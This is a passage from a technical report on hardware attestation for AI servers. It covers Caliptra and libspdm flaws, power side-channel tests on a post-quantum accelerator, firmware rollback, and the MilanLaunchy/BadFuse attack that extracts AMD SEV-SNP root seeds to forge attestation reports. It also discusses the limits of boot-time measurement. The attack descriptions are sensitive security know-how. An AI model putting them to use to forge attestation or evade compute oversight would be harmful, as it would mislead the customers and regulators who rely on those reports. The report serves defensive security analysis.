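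The fourth flaw was in encryption. OSV's *AES-256-GCM Authentication Tag Does Not Cover First Ciphertext Blocks* (2026) reports that Caliptra's authentication tag, which should reveal any change to encrypted data, in some cases left out the beginning of the data. The fifth, CVE-2026-11835, let an attacker change firmware after it was verified but before it was loaded. Four of the five flaws concern subsystem mode or the MCU.

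### Missing permission checks

Caliptra's developers wrote its firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), an audit by NCC Group, found only one possible case of memory corruption, with low impact, which suggests that using Rust helped. However, the firmware had hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's responsibility for memory safety. The auditors did not have time to review them all, so they concentrated on those that outside input could reach.

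Rust cannot determine who should be allowed to give a command. In MacDonald and colleagues' classification, 15 of the 34 known bugs involve missing authorisation, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that can change between a check and its use. Only two are labelled as memory errors, one an out-of-bounds read and the other an untrusted pointer.

Two of the bugs that maintainers fixed without an advisory directly affect attestation. A command that adds entries to a measurement register did not check the caller's privileges. Another command recorded a measurement supplied by the caller instead of the one Caliptra had just verified. Code with bugs like these can compile and run without crashing while Caliptra signs a report containing a hash the caller chose. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to know which callers and values Caliptra should trust.

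### Two flaws in libspdm

Published flaws in libspdm, the SPDM reference code, also involve trusting the wrong input. In the session flaw found through formal analysis, a device could accept the wrong kind of proof of a requester's identity. According to the vulnerability record republished by the security company Intruder, all branches from 1.0 to 2.3 had this flaw, and the older branches are no longer maintained. A manufacturer that built a network card's firmware on version 2.0 would have to move to a newer branch or write its own patch.

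The second flaw affected the requester. A device reports its time limit for cryptographic work as an exponent. According to Intruder, libspdm stored the exponent without checking it and used it to calculate how long to wait. A malicious card could therefore interfere with the time limit of the BMC verifying it. Version 2.3.3 fixes this, and requesters on older versions can stop communicating with any device that reports an exponent of 64 or more.

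### Bugs that no firmware update can fix

The contents of a chip's ROM are part of its physical layout. A manufacturer can correct the ROM in later chips, but existing chips keep the old code permanently. The same is true of mistakes in the circuits.

At least ten of Caliptra's 34 known bugs were in ROM code. The debug-token flaw, for example, affects ROM versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 as well as the firmware. Another bug left the operating mode out of the ROM's measurements, so a verifier could not use them to tell whether the chip was in passive or subsystem mode. The version numbers do not show how many finished chips contain the affected ROMs.

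Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) reports that the ROM signature check in four of its chip models may accept an invalid signature. Anyone who can replace the firmware in the chip's flash memory could then bypass secure boot.

A verifier can respond to a ROM flaw by trusting the affected chips less. SPDM has a measurement type for unchangeable code, which would let the verifier identify those chips if their manufacturer chose to report that measurement. The risk grows with time, because better bug-finding tools may reveal flaws in a ROM years after the chips shipped.

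### Power measurements on the post-quantum accelerator

Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum signatures, has no programmable parts, so a firmware update cannot change it. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* reports that Caliptra 2.0 includes the first release of Adams Bridge and Caliptra 2.1 includes the second.

In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh ran an early, unprotected version of the accelerator on a programmable test chip and recorded its power use while it signed. From 10,000 recordings, they recovered coefficients of the secret signing key with a 99.99 per cent success rate. The attack needs physical access. It was easier because the accelerator signed without fresh randomness, which made its behaviour more predictable.

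Later versions added masking and shuffling, which varies the order of operations. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, in *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, report a sixfold overhead in the accelerator's area from this protection. They explain that the design masks only one multiplication step and the first stage of the transform that follows, and relies on shuffling for the later stages.

Researchers have tested the protected versions with a standard leakage test, which compares power traces for fixed and random data. A score outside ±4.5 suggests that information is leaking.

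| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Measured traces from a test chip, up to one million | Within ±4.5 for the multiplication and the transform |
| Saarinen | Simulation of version 1.0, 11,000 traces | 185.5 while the accelerator unpacks the secret key |
| Iskander and Kirah | Simulation, 10,000 traces from each of two groups | 13.18 for a part of the transform that includes masked and unmasked stages |

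In *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, the designers, Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026), claim to have eliminated the simplest kind of leakage "in critical datapaths". This is compatible with Saarinen's *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (2025), because the largest leak in Saarinen's simulation occurred before the masked steps, while the key was still in plain form. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the designers' claim. It first reported a pass and now, after a correction to the test inputs, reports a failure. But because the test window also covers an unmasked stage, the failure does not prove that the masking itself leaks. Iskander and Kirah also found that the shuffling has only 64 possible orders per layer.

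None of these tests recovered a key from a protected version. Saarinen thinks the accelerator's speed may protect it in practice, since it moves so many bits at once that an attacker learns little about any single bit. But a deceptive owner could collect far more traces than a million-trace test does. At the speed Saarinen gives for version 1.0, computing a million signatures takes about four minutes.

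Saarinen also found a problem in how the accelerator reports signature verification results. For some malformed signatures, it returned a value that firmware could mistake for a match unless the firmware made an extra check, which the hardware documentation did not mention. Caliptra's developers had already added this check to their firmware and agreed to document it, but a company using the open accelerator with its own firmware could easily have missed it.

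### Audits under the SAFE programme

NCC Group carried out its 2023 audit under SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), an Open Compute Project programme that began that year. Two consultants spent 30 person-days testing Caliptra's ROM and firmware. The most serious flaw was in the ROM, where a malicious host chip could have made Caliptra verify a clean firmware image and then load a malicious one. Flaws in the signing service could also have let one user's changes affect the measurements reported for another. The auditors confirmed fixes for all their findings by 13 October 2023, four months before version 1.0.

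Kisliakov and colleagues were less satisfied with the defences against glitching, which covered only functions that developers had marked by hand. The auditors compared this approach to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended sensors and other hardware defences.

According to the Open Compute Project, before SAFE buyers often commissioned a review when they bought a device and never repeated it, so flaws introduced by later updates went undetected. SAFE gives vendors a list of approved reviewers and a process for examining each new release. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes three levels of review. Scope 1 covers attacks on a single component, Scope 2 adds the interaction between components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. The reviews do not give devices a pass or fail result. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center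 Security Picture* reports that in January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a separate set of security requirements for devices.

The vendor decides whether to publish anything from a SAFE review, but it must publish a short report to claim SAFE's endorsement. IOActive, one of the reviewers, offers a confidential full report and a signed short one for publication (*OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services*, 2026). NCC Group's full report on Caliptra is public, so anyone can see what the auditors did not have time to check. For a closed product, a buyer may see only the short report, and may never learn of a review that the vendor kept private.

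### Early exposure or immature code

Caliptra's list of bugs may be long because its openness exposed flaws that closed products also have, or because its code is immature. Mjolnir's results allow a rough comparison between projects, because the same model scanned all of them.

| Code | Lines | Confirmed bugs per Flash scan | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 12,500 | 8 (average of three scans) | 0.6 |
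| Caliptra MCU ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Caliptra signing service | 14,300 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan boot firmware | 1,300 | 3 | 2.3 |
| OpenTitan circuit design | 23,500 | 5 | 0.2 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 10 | 1.3 |

Immaturity may not fully explain these bugs. OpenTitan already ships in Chromebooks, yet its boot firmware had more bugs per line than Caliptra's, although three bugs are too few to say much. Such flaws also persist in older standard code. CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) describes a memory error in the reference code for the TPM, a much older root of trust.

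Other evidence does suggest that the code is immature. The known bugs include basic omissions, such as five commands that did not check the caller's privileges, and the advisories are concentrated in parts that were new in version 2. By contrast, Mjolnir's review left no findings in the signing service, where the 2023 audit had found several flaws. This may be because repeated scrutiny improves code, but the reviewer agent rejected all seven initial reports about that service and is known to dismiss real bugs.

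Both explanations are probably right. Caliptra's newer code was not ready to be relied on heavily in early 2026, and its openness let NVIDIA, university researchers and outside auditors find the problems, often before the affected versions could have reached many chips. But attackers can search open code too, and they benefit most from ROM flaws that nobody can patch.

Outsiders cannot make this comparison for closed roots of trust, such as those in NVIDIA's GPUs. A short list of advisories could mean that the code is good, that few people have examined it, or that the manufacturer fixed its bugs without announcing them. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, one of SAFE's aims is to overcome vendors' competitive objections to sharing source code with independent testers. A regulator could ask for the full SAFE report on the same confidential terms, and for a scan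 of the source code. Mjolnir can run on a local model, so the manufacturer would not have to send its code to an outside AI company.

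## Firmware rollback, version counters and the attack on AMD EPYC Milan

A signature on firmware stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in the code. Suppose a manufacturer signs version 5 of a network card's firmware, discovers a serious bug and releases version 6. Secure boot still accepts version 5, so an intruder who can write to the card's storage can carry out a *rollback attack* by reinstalling version 5 and exploiting the bug, which by then is probably public. The manufacturer could revoke the key that signed version 5, but that would also block every good release signed with the same key.

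A chip has three main defences against rollback. It can store a minimum firmware version in fuses and refuse anything older. It can report its firmware version in attestations, so a verifier can reject an old one. Or it can derive its signing key from the version, so old firmware cannot sign as new firmware. All three use the security version number (SVN), which rises only with security fixes, so releases that fix only ordinary bugs can share a number.

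### A minimum version in fuses

Caliptra's ROM does not boot firmware whose security version number (SVN) is below the minimum stored in the chip's fuses, even if the signature is valid. The SVN is in the firmware's signed header, so an attacker cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

A blown fuse cannot be reset, so a fuse counter cannot use ordinary binary, where going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) returns a bit to 0. Instead, each step usually uses up one fuse. The CHIPS Alliance sets aside 128 bits for the version of Caliptra's own firmware. It requires room for at least 64 steps and expects manufacturers to use them "sparingly". Raising the minimum version every month would use up 64 steps in just over five years, after which the chip could not block any more versions.

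Installing new firmware does not have to raise the minimum immediately. A new release may crash servers or slow them down, and an operator that has installed it on thousands of machines will then want the previous one back. The CHIPS Alliance calls the ability to return to earlier firmware, alongside strict rollback protection, "a critical capability for hyperscalers", the largest cloud operators. An operator can install the release, watch it for a few weeks and then raise the minimum, but until then an intruder can also go back to the old version.

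The ability to raise the minimum also needs protection, because an attacker who set it above every existing release would leave the chip with no firmware it could boot. The specification therefore requires chip makers to control who can program fuses in the field, but lets them decide how.

### Two version numbers in one certificate

Caliptra's FMC alias certificate contains two entries in the DICE extension format, one for the minimum firmware version set in the fuses and one for the version that booted. A verifier that requires a fix introduced in version 7 could interpret them as follows.

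| Minimum in fuses | Firmware version | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | The fix is present, and the chip refuses older versions | Accept |
| 5 | 7 | The fix is present, but the chip could boot version 5 or 6 next time | Accept for now, and ask the owner to raise the minimum |
| 5 | 6 | The chip allowed firmware without the fix | Reject |
| 7 | 6 | The chip's version check did not take effect | Reject and investigate |

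The firmware and fuse versions normally differ while an operator is introducing a new release, so a verifier should not reject a chip for that alone. It should first compare the firmware version with its own minimum, then treat a lower fuse version as a warning about the next boot. An owner could pass a check with version 7, restart with version 5 and return to version 7 before the next check. Caliptra's cumulative record of its firmware goes back only to the last cold boot. If the time between checks matters, the verifier should therefore require the minimum version in the fuses to be raised.

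Setting a single fuse permanently disables Caliptra's rollback protection. The fuse exists for manufacturers that prefer to manage firmware versions with a separate chip on the circuit board. Once the fuse is set, the ROM skips the version comparison, and any correctly signed release can boot. Caliptra still reports which version is running.

If the fuse that disables rollback protection is set, Caliptra records the minimum version as 0 in the register where it measures its boot settings. A 0 could also mean that nobody has ever raised the minimum, but the same measurement includes the state of the fuse. The FMC alias certificate also contains a hash of the chip's settings, including the fuse, and a verifier can compare that hash with the reference value for a chip with rollback protection. The verifier should do this every time, because a manufacturer may allow owners to set the fuse after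 delivery.

### A signing key for each version

AMD's EPYC server processors use the third defence. Their SEV-SNP feature (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine from the cloud operator running the server. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory and restricts access to it. A security processor inside the chip signs attestation reports, which the customer can check before sending any secrets.

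Earlier versions of SEV signed attestation reports with one fixed key per chip. An operator could install old firmware, exploit a bug to extract the key and then sign reports that listed any version. Updating the firmware did not prevent this, because the key stayed the same.

SEV-SNP arrived with Milan, the third generation of EPYC, and introduced the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key* (VCEK). According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each combination of chip and firmware versions has its own key. On Milan, the key's certificate lists separate version numbers for the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. AMD's server creates the certificate on request and makes it valid for seven years. Customers therefore have to reject old firmware versions explicitly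 rather than wait for their certificates to expire.

The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) describes a related scheme for TPMs, in which a verifier can learn the TPM's current firmware version from a version field in a credential.

### How the hash chain works

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, reverse-engineered the way AMD derives the key. The chip's boot ROM starts with a secret, *s*₂₅₅, which it derives from a root seed in the fuses. It then hashes that secret repeatedly:

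*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

where H is SHA-384. Firmware with version *v* corresponds to *s*ᵥ, which takes 255 − *v* hashes to reach. Suppose that a chip's bootloader has version 203 and an older one has version 200.

| Bootloader version | Hashes from *s*₂₅₅ | Secrets that anyone with this one can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55 | Version 200 and older |
| 203 | 52 | Version 203 and older |
| 255 | 0 | Every version |

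The two secrets are three hashes apart:

*s*₂₀₀ = H(H(H(*s*₂₀₃))).

Hashing the secret for version 203 three times with SHA-384 produces the secret for version 200 and takes almost no time. Nobody knows a feasible way to invert SHA-384, so an attacker who exploits a bug in version 200 cannot compute the secret for version 203.

The SEV firmware and microcode have version numbers too, so the derivation continues with another chain for each field. The next chain starts from

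H(00000000 ‖ *s*₂₀₃),

where the zeros stand for eight zero bytes. Without them, the starting value would be H(*s*₂₀₃), which is *s*₂₀₂. A bootloader with version 202 could then compute keys that should belong only to version 203. After the last field, the firmware turns the result into an elliptic-curve signing key.

This method does not use up a fuse for each new version, and it allows downgrades. An operator can set the chip to report a lower version than it is running, but not a higher one. According to enclaive's *amd sev pki*, the ability to compute older keys also lets customers move secrets from an earlier version to the current one.

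Once the firmware lowers the version number of an early component, it can set any number for the later ones, including 255 for the microcode. Buhren and colleagues do not consider this a vulnerability, because the early component has higher privileges and its known flaws could expose the later components' secrets anyway. Customers still have to set a minimum version for every component, because a high microcode version is not reassuring if the bootloader is old.

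The version numbers also do not cover every fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a December 2025 firmware update for Milan that left the bootloader's version number unchanged. A separate bit in the platform information shows that the fix is present. A verifier that checked only the bootloader's version could not tell whether the fix was installed.

AMD's keys depend on a security version number (SVN), whereas DICE keys depend on a hash of the code. Two releases with the same SVN get the same key, so an operator can switch between them without a new certificate. However, any code that the ROM accepts as version 203 gets the key for version 203, including code signed by someone who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key.

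Buhren and colleagues exploited this dependence on version numbers. They briefly lowered the processor's voltage so that the ROM accepted their own signing key, then loaded firmware labelled version 255. This gave them the start of the chain, from which they derived valid keys for every firmware version of a Milan processor. The special equipment cost about $42, but they needed physical access, which the usual threat model for this kind of protection excludes.

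### MilanLaunchy: running old firmware

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted the root seed using software alone. They tested Milan-generation EPYC 7413 processors on a Tyan server motherboard. They assume an attacker who controls the server's software and can rewrite the flash chip that stores the security processor's firmware, for example through the BMC. A dishonest cloud operator, or a remote intruder who had taken over enough of the machine, could do both without opening the server.

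The first of the two stages, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor. It exploits a flaw in how Milan's ROM handles encrypted firmware. The signature covers the encrypted file but not the decrypted code, so someone who can change the decryption key can change the decrypted code without invalidating the signature. Milan checks the decryption key, but the check relies on a secret that is the same in every Milan processor.

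AMD had disclosed the flaw in November 2021. According to the vulnerability record republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, attackers might run arbitrary code on the security processor when it used encrypted firmware. Shen and Qin report that, in response, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's SVN. But AMD could not change the ROM in existing chips, and Milan has no fuse-based minimum SVN for the bootloader, so anyone who can write to the flash chip can still install the old firmware.

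At this point the versioned key still worked as intended, and its protection failed only in the second stage. The attacker's code was running as an old bootloader, so the ROM gave it only the secrets for that version. The code could not sign a report for patched firmware, and a customer who required the newer version would have rejected any report it did sign.

### BadFuse: writing to fuses that software cannot read

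After the ROM loads the root seed from its fuses, AMD's hardware lock blocks further reads until the next power cycle, and software that tries to read those fuses gets only zeros. A separate circuit programs the fuses, and server makers can use it to restrict a processor to their own boot firmware. But Shen and Qin found that the bootloader could also use this circuit to write to security-critical fuses, including those that hold the root seed.

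They describe two ways in which this missing write protection exposes the seed:

- The attacker can store a hash of their own public key in fuses that the ROM consults before AMD's built-in key. The ROM then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed and labelled as version 255, and gives it the start of the hash chain.
- The attacker can learn the seed from the effects of writing to it. Setting a fuse that is already 1 changes nothing, while setting one that is 0 changes the chip's signing key. The key therefore reveals what the fuse contained, even though software cannot read it.

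The second method destroys the original seed in the chip by turning its zeros into ones, though the attacker now has a copy. AMD had designed error checks that could have detected such changes, but Shen and Qin found them disabled.

With the root seed, an attacker can compute the key for any firmware version and sign reports on an ordinary computer. The reports can list firmware that AMD has not released. AMD's certificate specification describes a way for customers to fetch certificates for future versions in advance, so such a report could come with a genuine certificate. Neither a fresh nonce nor a higher minimum version would help the customer detect the forgery.

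A version-bound key therefore protects a verifier only if the root seed stays secret from every old version that the chip can still run. Each old version receives only its own value in the hash chain, but it may be able to obtain the seed in another way. On Milan, one old version that had a known flaw and could access the fuse programmer was enough to undo the protection for all later versions. A minimum version set in fuses would have blocked this attack if it had been high enough to exclude the vulnerable bootloader.

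### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert did not think BadFuse required any action. AMD reasoned that an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a security brief published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. It says the attack is not possible on Milan firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards and does not mention BadFuse. For some Threadripper PRO workstation processors, it recommends protecting the flash chip from unauthorised changes. Shen and Qin explain that these processors have the same vulnerable ROM but no versioned keys.

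AMD is right that BadFuse depends on an earlier attack. Its advice helps an owner who wants to keep intruders out, who can install current firmware and protect the flash chip. But it does not help a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and send reports that list the current version. AMD treats the 2021 update as closing the first stage, but for this customer the update helped only while the seed remained secret.

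A customer or regulator should therefore not rely on a Milan attestation report alone if the operator has a motive to deceive them. Patching the firmware does not solve this, because a forged report looks the same as one from a patched processor.

### Later processors and other designs

Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, so they do not have the flaw that MilanLaunchy exploits. Shen and Qin did not establish whether the seed fuses in these later processors are protected against writing. If they are not, an attacker who found another way to run code on the security processor could carry out a similar attack.

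An attacker can also forge a report without extracting the seed. *Mior* (XCA, September 2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, which redirects the security processor's memory reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The processor's startup checks still pass, but important memory protections are never set up, and a malicious operator can then forge valid attestation reports.

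Shen and Qin suggest several changes for future chips. The simplest is to block all writes to the seed's fuses after manufacture. AMD could also remove the option to replace its public key, or include that key in the derivation so that firmware signed with a different key would get different secrets. Deriving keys from the code itself, as DICE does, would also give altered firmware the wrong keys, but operators could no longer downgrade or use several releases under one version number.

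Caliptra already combines DICE keys with a minimum firmware version stored in fuses, and its hardware clears the UDS before any changeable code runs. Its threat table lists software overwriting a fuse seed used for storage encryption, but not the UDS seed. The project leaves much of the fuse hardware to each chip maker. A buyer should therefore ask whether any firmware the chip will still boot, including the oldest signed release, can write to the UDS fuses.

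## What a boot-time measurement says about a running device

Even when nobody can forge a chip's signature, a hash taken at boot shows only which firmware the device loaded. It does not establish that the device is still running that firmware or behaving safely. If a network card reports the hash of approved firmware version 6, an intruder may still have taken over the card a minute later, and version 6 may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Milan's vulnerable bootloader, for instance, was genuine and correctly signed.

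### Firmware that changed after the check

Even the conclusion about which firmware was loaded is wrong if a chip checks one version and runs another. CVE-2026-11835, a flaw in Caliptra's ROM that became public in August 2026, makes this possible. It affects updates to Caliptra's own firmware in subsystem mode, which take effect without restarting the whole chip.

During such an update, the ROM verifies the new firmware in shared memory and then copies it into the memory that Caliptra runs from. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check on the firmware's address. Without that check, the ROM could accept firmware from outside the area set aside for updates, in memory that another processor could still write to. That processor could change the firmware after the ROM verified it but before the ROM copied it. Caliptra would then run the altered firmware while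 its attestation still reported the hash of the approved version.

To exploit CVE-2026-11835, an attacker must first control the firmware on the MCU, the second processor in subsystem mode. The MCU must also have access to unprotected memory that Caliptra can read. If the chip also has the faulty check on MCU updates described in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), the attacker might use it to gain control of the firmware. The Caliptra project scored CVE-2026-11835 at 5.6 out of 10, rating the effect on integrity as high but assuming a local attacker with high privileges.

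The flaw affects ROM versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed version, so it is safer to assume that chips with that ROM are affected. As with any ROM flaw, chips already made will keep it.

In subsystem mode, Caliptra also controls which firmware the rest of the chip may run, so a verifier could not trust the chip's other measurements either. A cold boot should remove the altered firmware, because CHIPS Alliance documentation describes cold boots and updates as separate procedures and the advisory mentions only updates. But an attacker who still controlled the MCU could repeat the attack at the next update.

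### A recent signature on an old hash

The nonce in an SPDM request proves that the device signed its answer recently, but the device may have calculated the hash in that answer much earlier. For example, a card that last restarted in January could answer a request in June by signing the new nonce together with its measurements from January.

A device's SPDM capabilities response includes a flag that indicates whether its measurements are always fresh. If the flag is 1, DMTF requires the device to be able to recompute all its measurements without a reset and to return fresh values every time. If the flag is 0, the device may return values from its last reset. To get newer values, a verifier must first reset the device, and SPDM does not define how to do that.

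Repeated requests are therefore of limited use with a device whose flag is 0. They can show that it still has its key and has not restarted with different firmware, but the answers may stay the same if an intruder changes code in memory. If the device re-measures, repeated requests can reveal such a change, but only when it hashes the code in working memory rather than the stored copy, and manufacturers may differ on this. Even then, if the firmware being examined also does the hashing, malware that controls it can hash a clean copy instead.

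Since SPDM 1.3, a verifier can also ask a device for the measurements it will have after a pending firmware update (DMTF, *SPDM v1.3 Overview*, 2023). An operator could use this to stop an unapproved update before it takes effect. A verifier can also subscribe to notifications of changed measurements, but it has to rely on the device to send them.

### Records of updates since the last reset

A device can keep a log of the firmware it loads, its updates and its configuration, and protect the log with a hash-extend measurement. In DMTF's example, seven of the log's eleven entries contribute to two such measurements. The other four are informational and contribute to neither, so the hashes would not reveal a change to them. Each manufacturer decides which events to log and whether the log survives a reset.

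Caliptra keeps two records of its own firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* describes a "latest" register for the current version and a "journey" register that accumulates versions across updates. Suppose a chip boots firmware with hash *a*, updates to a vulnerable version with hash *b*, and then goes back to the original. The registers contain

Latest = H(0 ‖ *a*),

Journey = H(H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *a*).

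The latest register holds the same value as if the vulnerable version had never run, but the journey register does not, so a verifier can tell that the chip has been through updates. To find out which versions ran, the verifier needs Caliptra's log. The log does not survive an update, so the host chip has to save a copy beforehand. Without that copy, the verifier can only try known firmware hashes in different orders until the result matches.

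If version 2.1 keeps the same registers, the journey register could also help with CVE-2026-11835. A verifier could refuse reports from any chip that has an affected ROM and has updated its firmware since its last cold boot. This would work only if the altered firmware could not falsify the register.

After an update, Caliptra's new firmware checks that the saved measurements are consistent with these registers. If they are not, the firmware replaces its CDI with zeros, and its later attestations fail the certificate check. This consistency check protects the records but does not detect an intruder who takes over running firmware without an update.

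| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at boot | Unapproved firmware at startup | Everything that happens later |
| Repeated measurement | Changes to the code that the device measures | Injected code in unmeasured memory, altered data, and anything that comes and goes between checks |
| Measurement of a pending update | An unapproved update before it takes effect | Changes made without the update mechanism |
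| Log or journey register | Updates and other events that the device records | Injected code and altered data that cause no recorded event |

Boot-time measurements can also miss changed settings, because an intruder may be able to switch off a protection without changing any firmware. SPDM has a measurement type for firmware configuration, but the manufacturer decides what to include. In NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the first entry for the ConnectX-9 network card has this type and contains only a four-byte version number. A verifier therefore has to find out which settings, if any, a card's configuration entries cover.

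### Recording the path a program takes

Some attacks leave every byte of the code unchanged, so hashing it again still gives the approved value. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. If a bug lets an attacker overwrite that address, the processor continues somewhere else in the program. In *return-oriented programming*, an attacker chains several such jumps and can assemble harmful behaviour from fragments of approved code.

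*Control-flow attestation* is meant to detect this. Before deployment, the verifier builds a graph of the program's permitted jumps, calls and returns. The device records the path the program takes, signs the record and sends it to the verifier, which looks for steps that are not in the graph.

Early systems condensed the program's whole path into one hash. According to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026), reconstructing the path from that hash becomes infeasible as the program makes more jumps, so most recent systems send the full log. Many also rely on the device to send this evidence even when it is compromised. Newer *auditing* designs interrupt the program and send the log when storage fills up, a time limit passes or the program ends.

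Recording every jump slows a device down, and special hardware to do it faster is expensive. Two recent projects instead use existing processor features. *RunPBA* (2025) does this for microcontrollers, and *HPCCFA* (2026) uses the counters that processors keep for performance analysis to check enclaves, which are protected areas for sensitive programs. *HPCCFA* worked well on short or simple stretches of code but had a low detection rate on long, complex ones. It also explored adding measurement points to keep each stretch short. BMC firmware would probably be among the harder cases, because it runs continuously and handles many kinds of request.

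### An experiment on a GPU

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the first system to cover a program's path on both a main processor and a GPU. The team, mostly NVIDIA researchers, tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. WarpGuard checks the programs, called kernels, that an application sends to the GPU, but it does not check the GPU's own firmware.

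A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to log separately. NVIDIA's GPUs run them in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one record for the group. If the threads in a group take different branches, it records each branch. It also logs which GPU program the main processor started, where in the main processor's code the program was started, and with how many threads. This matters because an attacker could replace one program with another that also has an approved hash. For example, the attacker could replace an obstacle detector with an approved model that rarely reports obstacles.

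Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack that overwrites a return address on the GPU. The attack made the program run a function that adds 10 to a value instead of one that adds 1. Every address in the log belonged to approved code, so a check of the addresses alone found nothing wrong. WarpGuard detected the attack because the graph did not allow a jump from the end of one function into the other.

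That was one attack, so it does not give a detection rate. The researchers argued that WarpGuard would also detect replaced programs and altered launch settings, but they did not test this. The prototype lists the launches for a person to inspect and does not check the main processor's log.

WarpGuard can record every function the GPU enters or every *basic block*, a run of instructions without a branch.

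| Workload | Slowdown, functions | Slowdown, basic blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models | 1.9 to 6.9 times | 15.5 to 120 times |
| Scientific benchmarks, average | 26.7 times | 39.3 times |

The benchmark averages include some very short jobs, in which preparing the programs for logging took much longer than running them. With function records, one long-running benchmark slowed by a factor of only 1.3. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. On main processors, hardware tracing can keep the overhead below 5 per cent, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs.

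WarpGuard would not help a regulator who distrusts a data centre's owner, even if it were much faster, because it relies on the operating system and GPU drivers, which the owner controls. It also does not cover programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running, or injected code, which is possible because NVIDIA GPUs do not mark data memory as non-executable. Its log is in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might alter it before the main processor reads it.

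Research on GPU firmware still focuses on loading. On Arm's Mali GPUs, the operating system loads firmware for the GPU's controller without checking its signature, so an attacker who replaces the firmware can steal protected data or change an AI model's results. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) addresses this attack by having a more privileged layer of software check the signature and version, then lock the firmware's memory before the GPU can use it. Locking the memory closes the same kind of gap between check and use as in CVE-2026-11835. Hasan measured an average check time of 1.34 milliseconds, but in an emulation rather than on a real GPU. FAARM does not monitor the firmware once it is running.

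None of these experiments, then, attested the running firmware of a server GPU or a BMC.

### Frequent resets and small firmware

A defender of boot-time measurement could reply that the gap is small in practice if devices restart often and their firmware is short. A reset removes malware that exists only in working memory, and the next boot produces new measurements. If the intruder used a password that the owner has since changed, the reset may end the attack.

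Resetting a device helps much less if the flaw that let the intruder in is still there. Suppose a BMC resets once a day and an automated attack takes one minute to regain control. The intruder then controls the BMC for all but one minute of each day, while a verifier that checks only just after each reset finds nothing wrong. Altered settings in permanent storage can also survive resets. Malware that can fake a firmware update, as iLOBleed did, could fake a reset too, so the verifier should trigger the reset through hardware that the firmware cannot block.

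The argument for small firmware is strongest for code that runs briefly at startup and then hands over control. The formally verified DICE layer 0 finishes in a fraction of a second, so an attacker has little time to interfere with it. But other firmware runs for months and accepts commands the whole time. Small firmware can also have many bugs, as Mjolnir's scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware showed.

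Resetting a GPU ends whatever job it is running, which is expensive if thousands of GPUs are training a model together. GPU firmware can also change between restarts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA usually ships firmware for one of the GPU's internal processors with its drivers, which makes updates at run time easier. A regulator would therefore do better to require fresh measurements at unpredictable times than to rely on a daily reset. Even then, the regulator would learn which code was present but not what it was doing.

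## Which parts of an AI server can be attested today

Only parts that can sign their responses can be attested. In current AI servers, the GPUs and many network cards can do this. Several of the parts that connect and power them report only an unsigned version number to the administrator.

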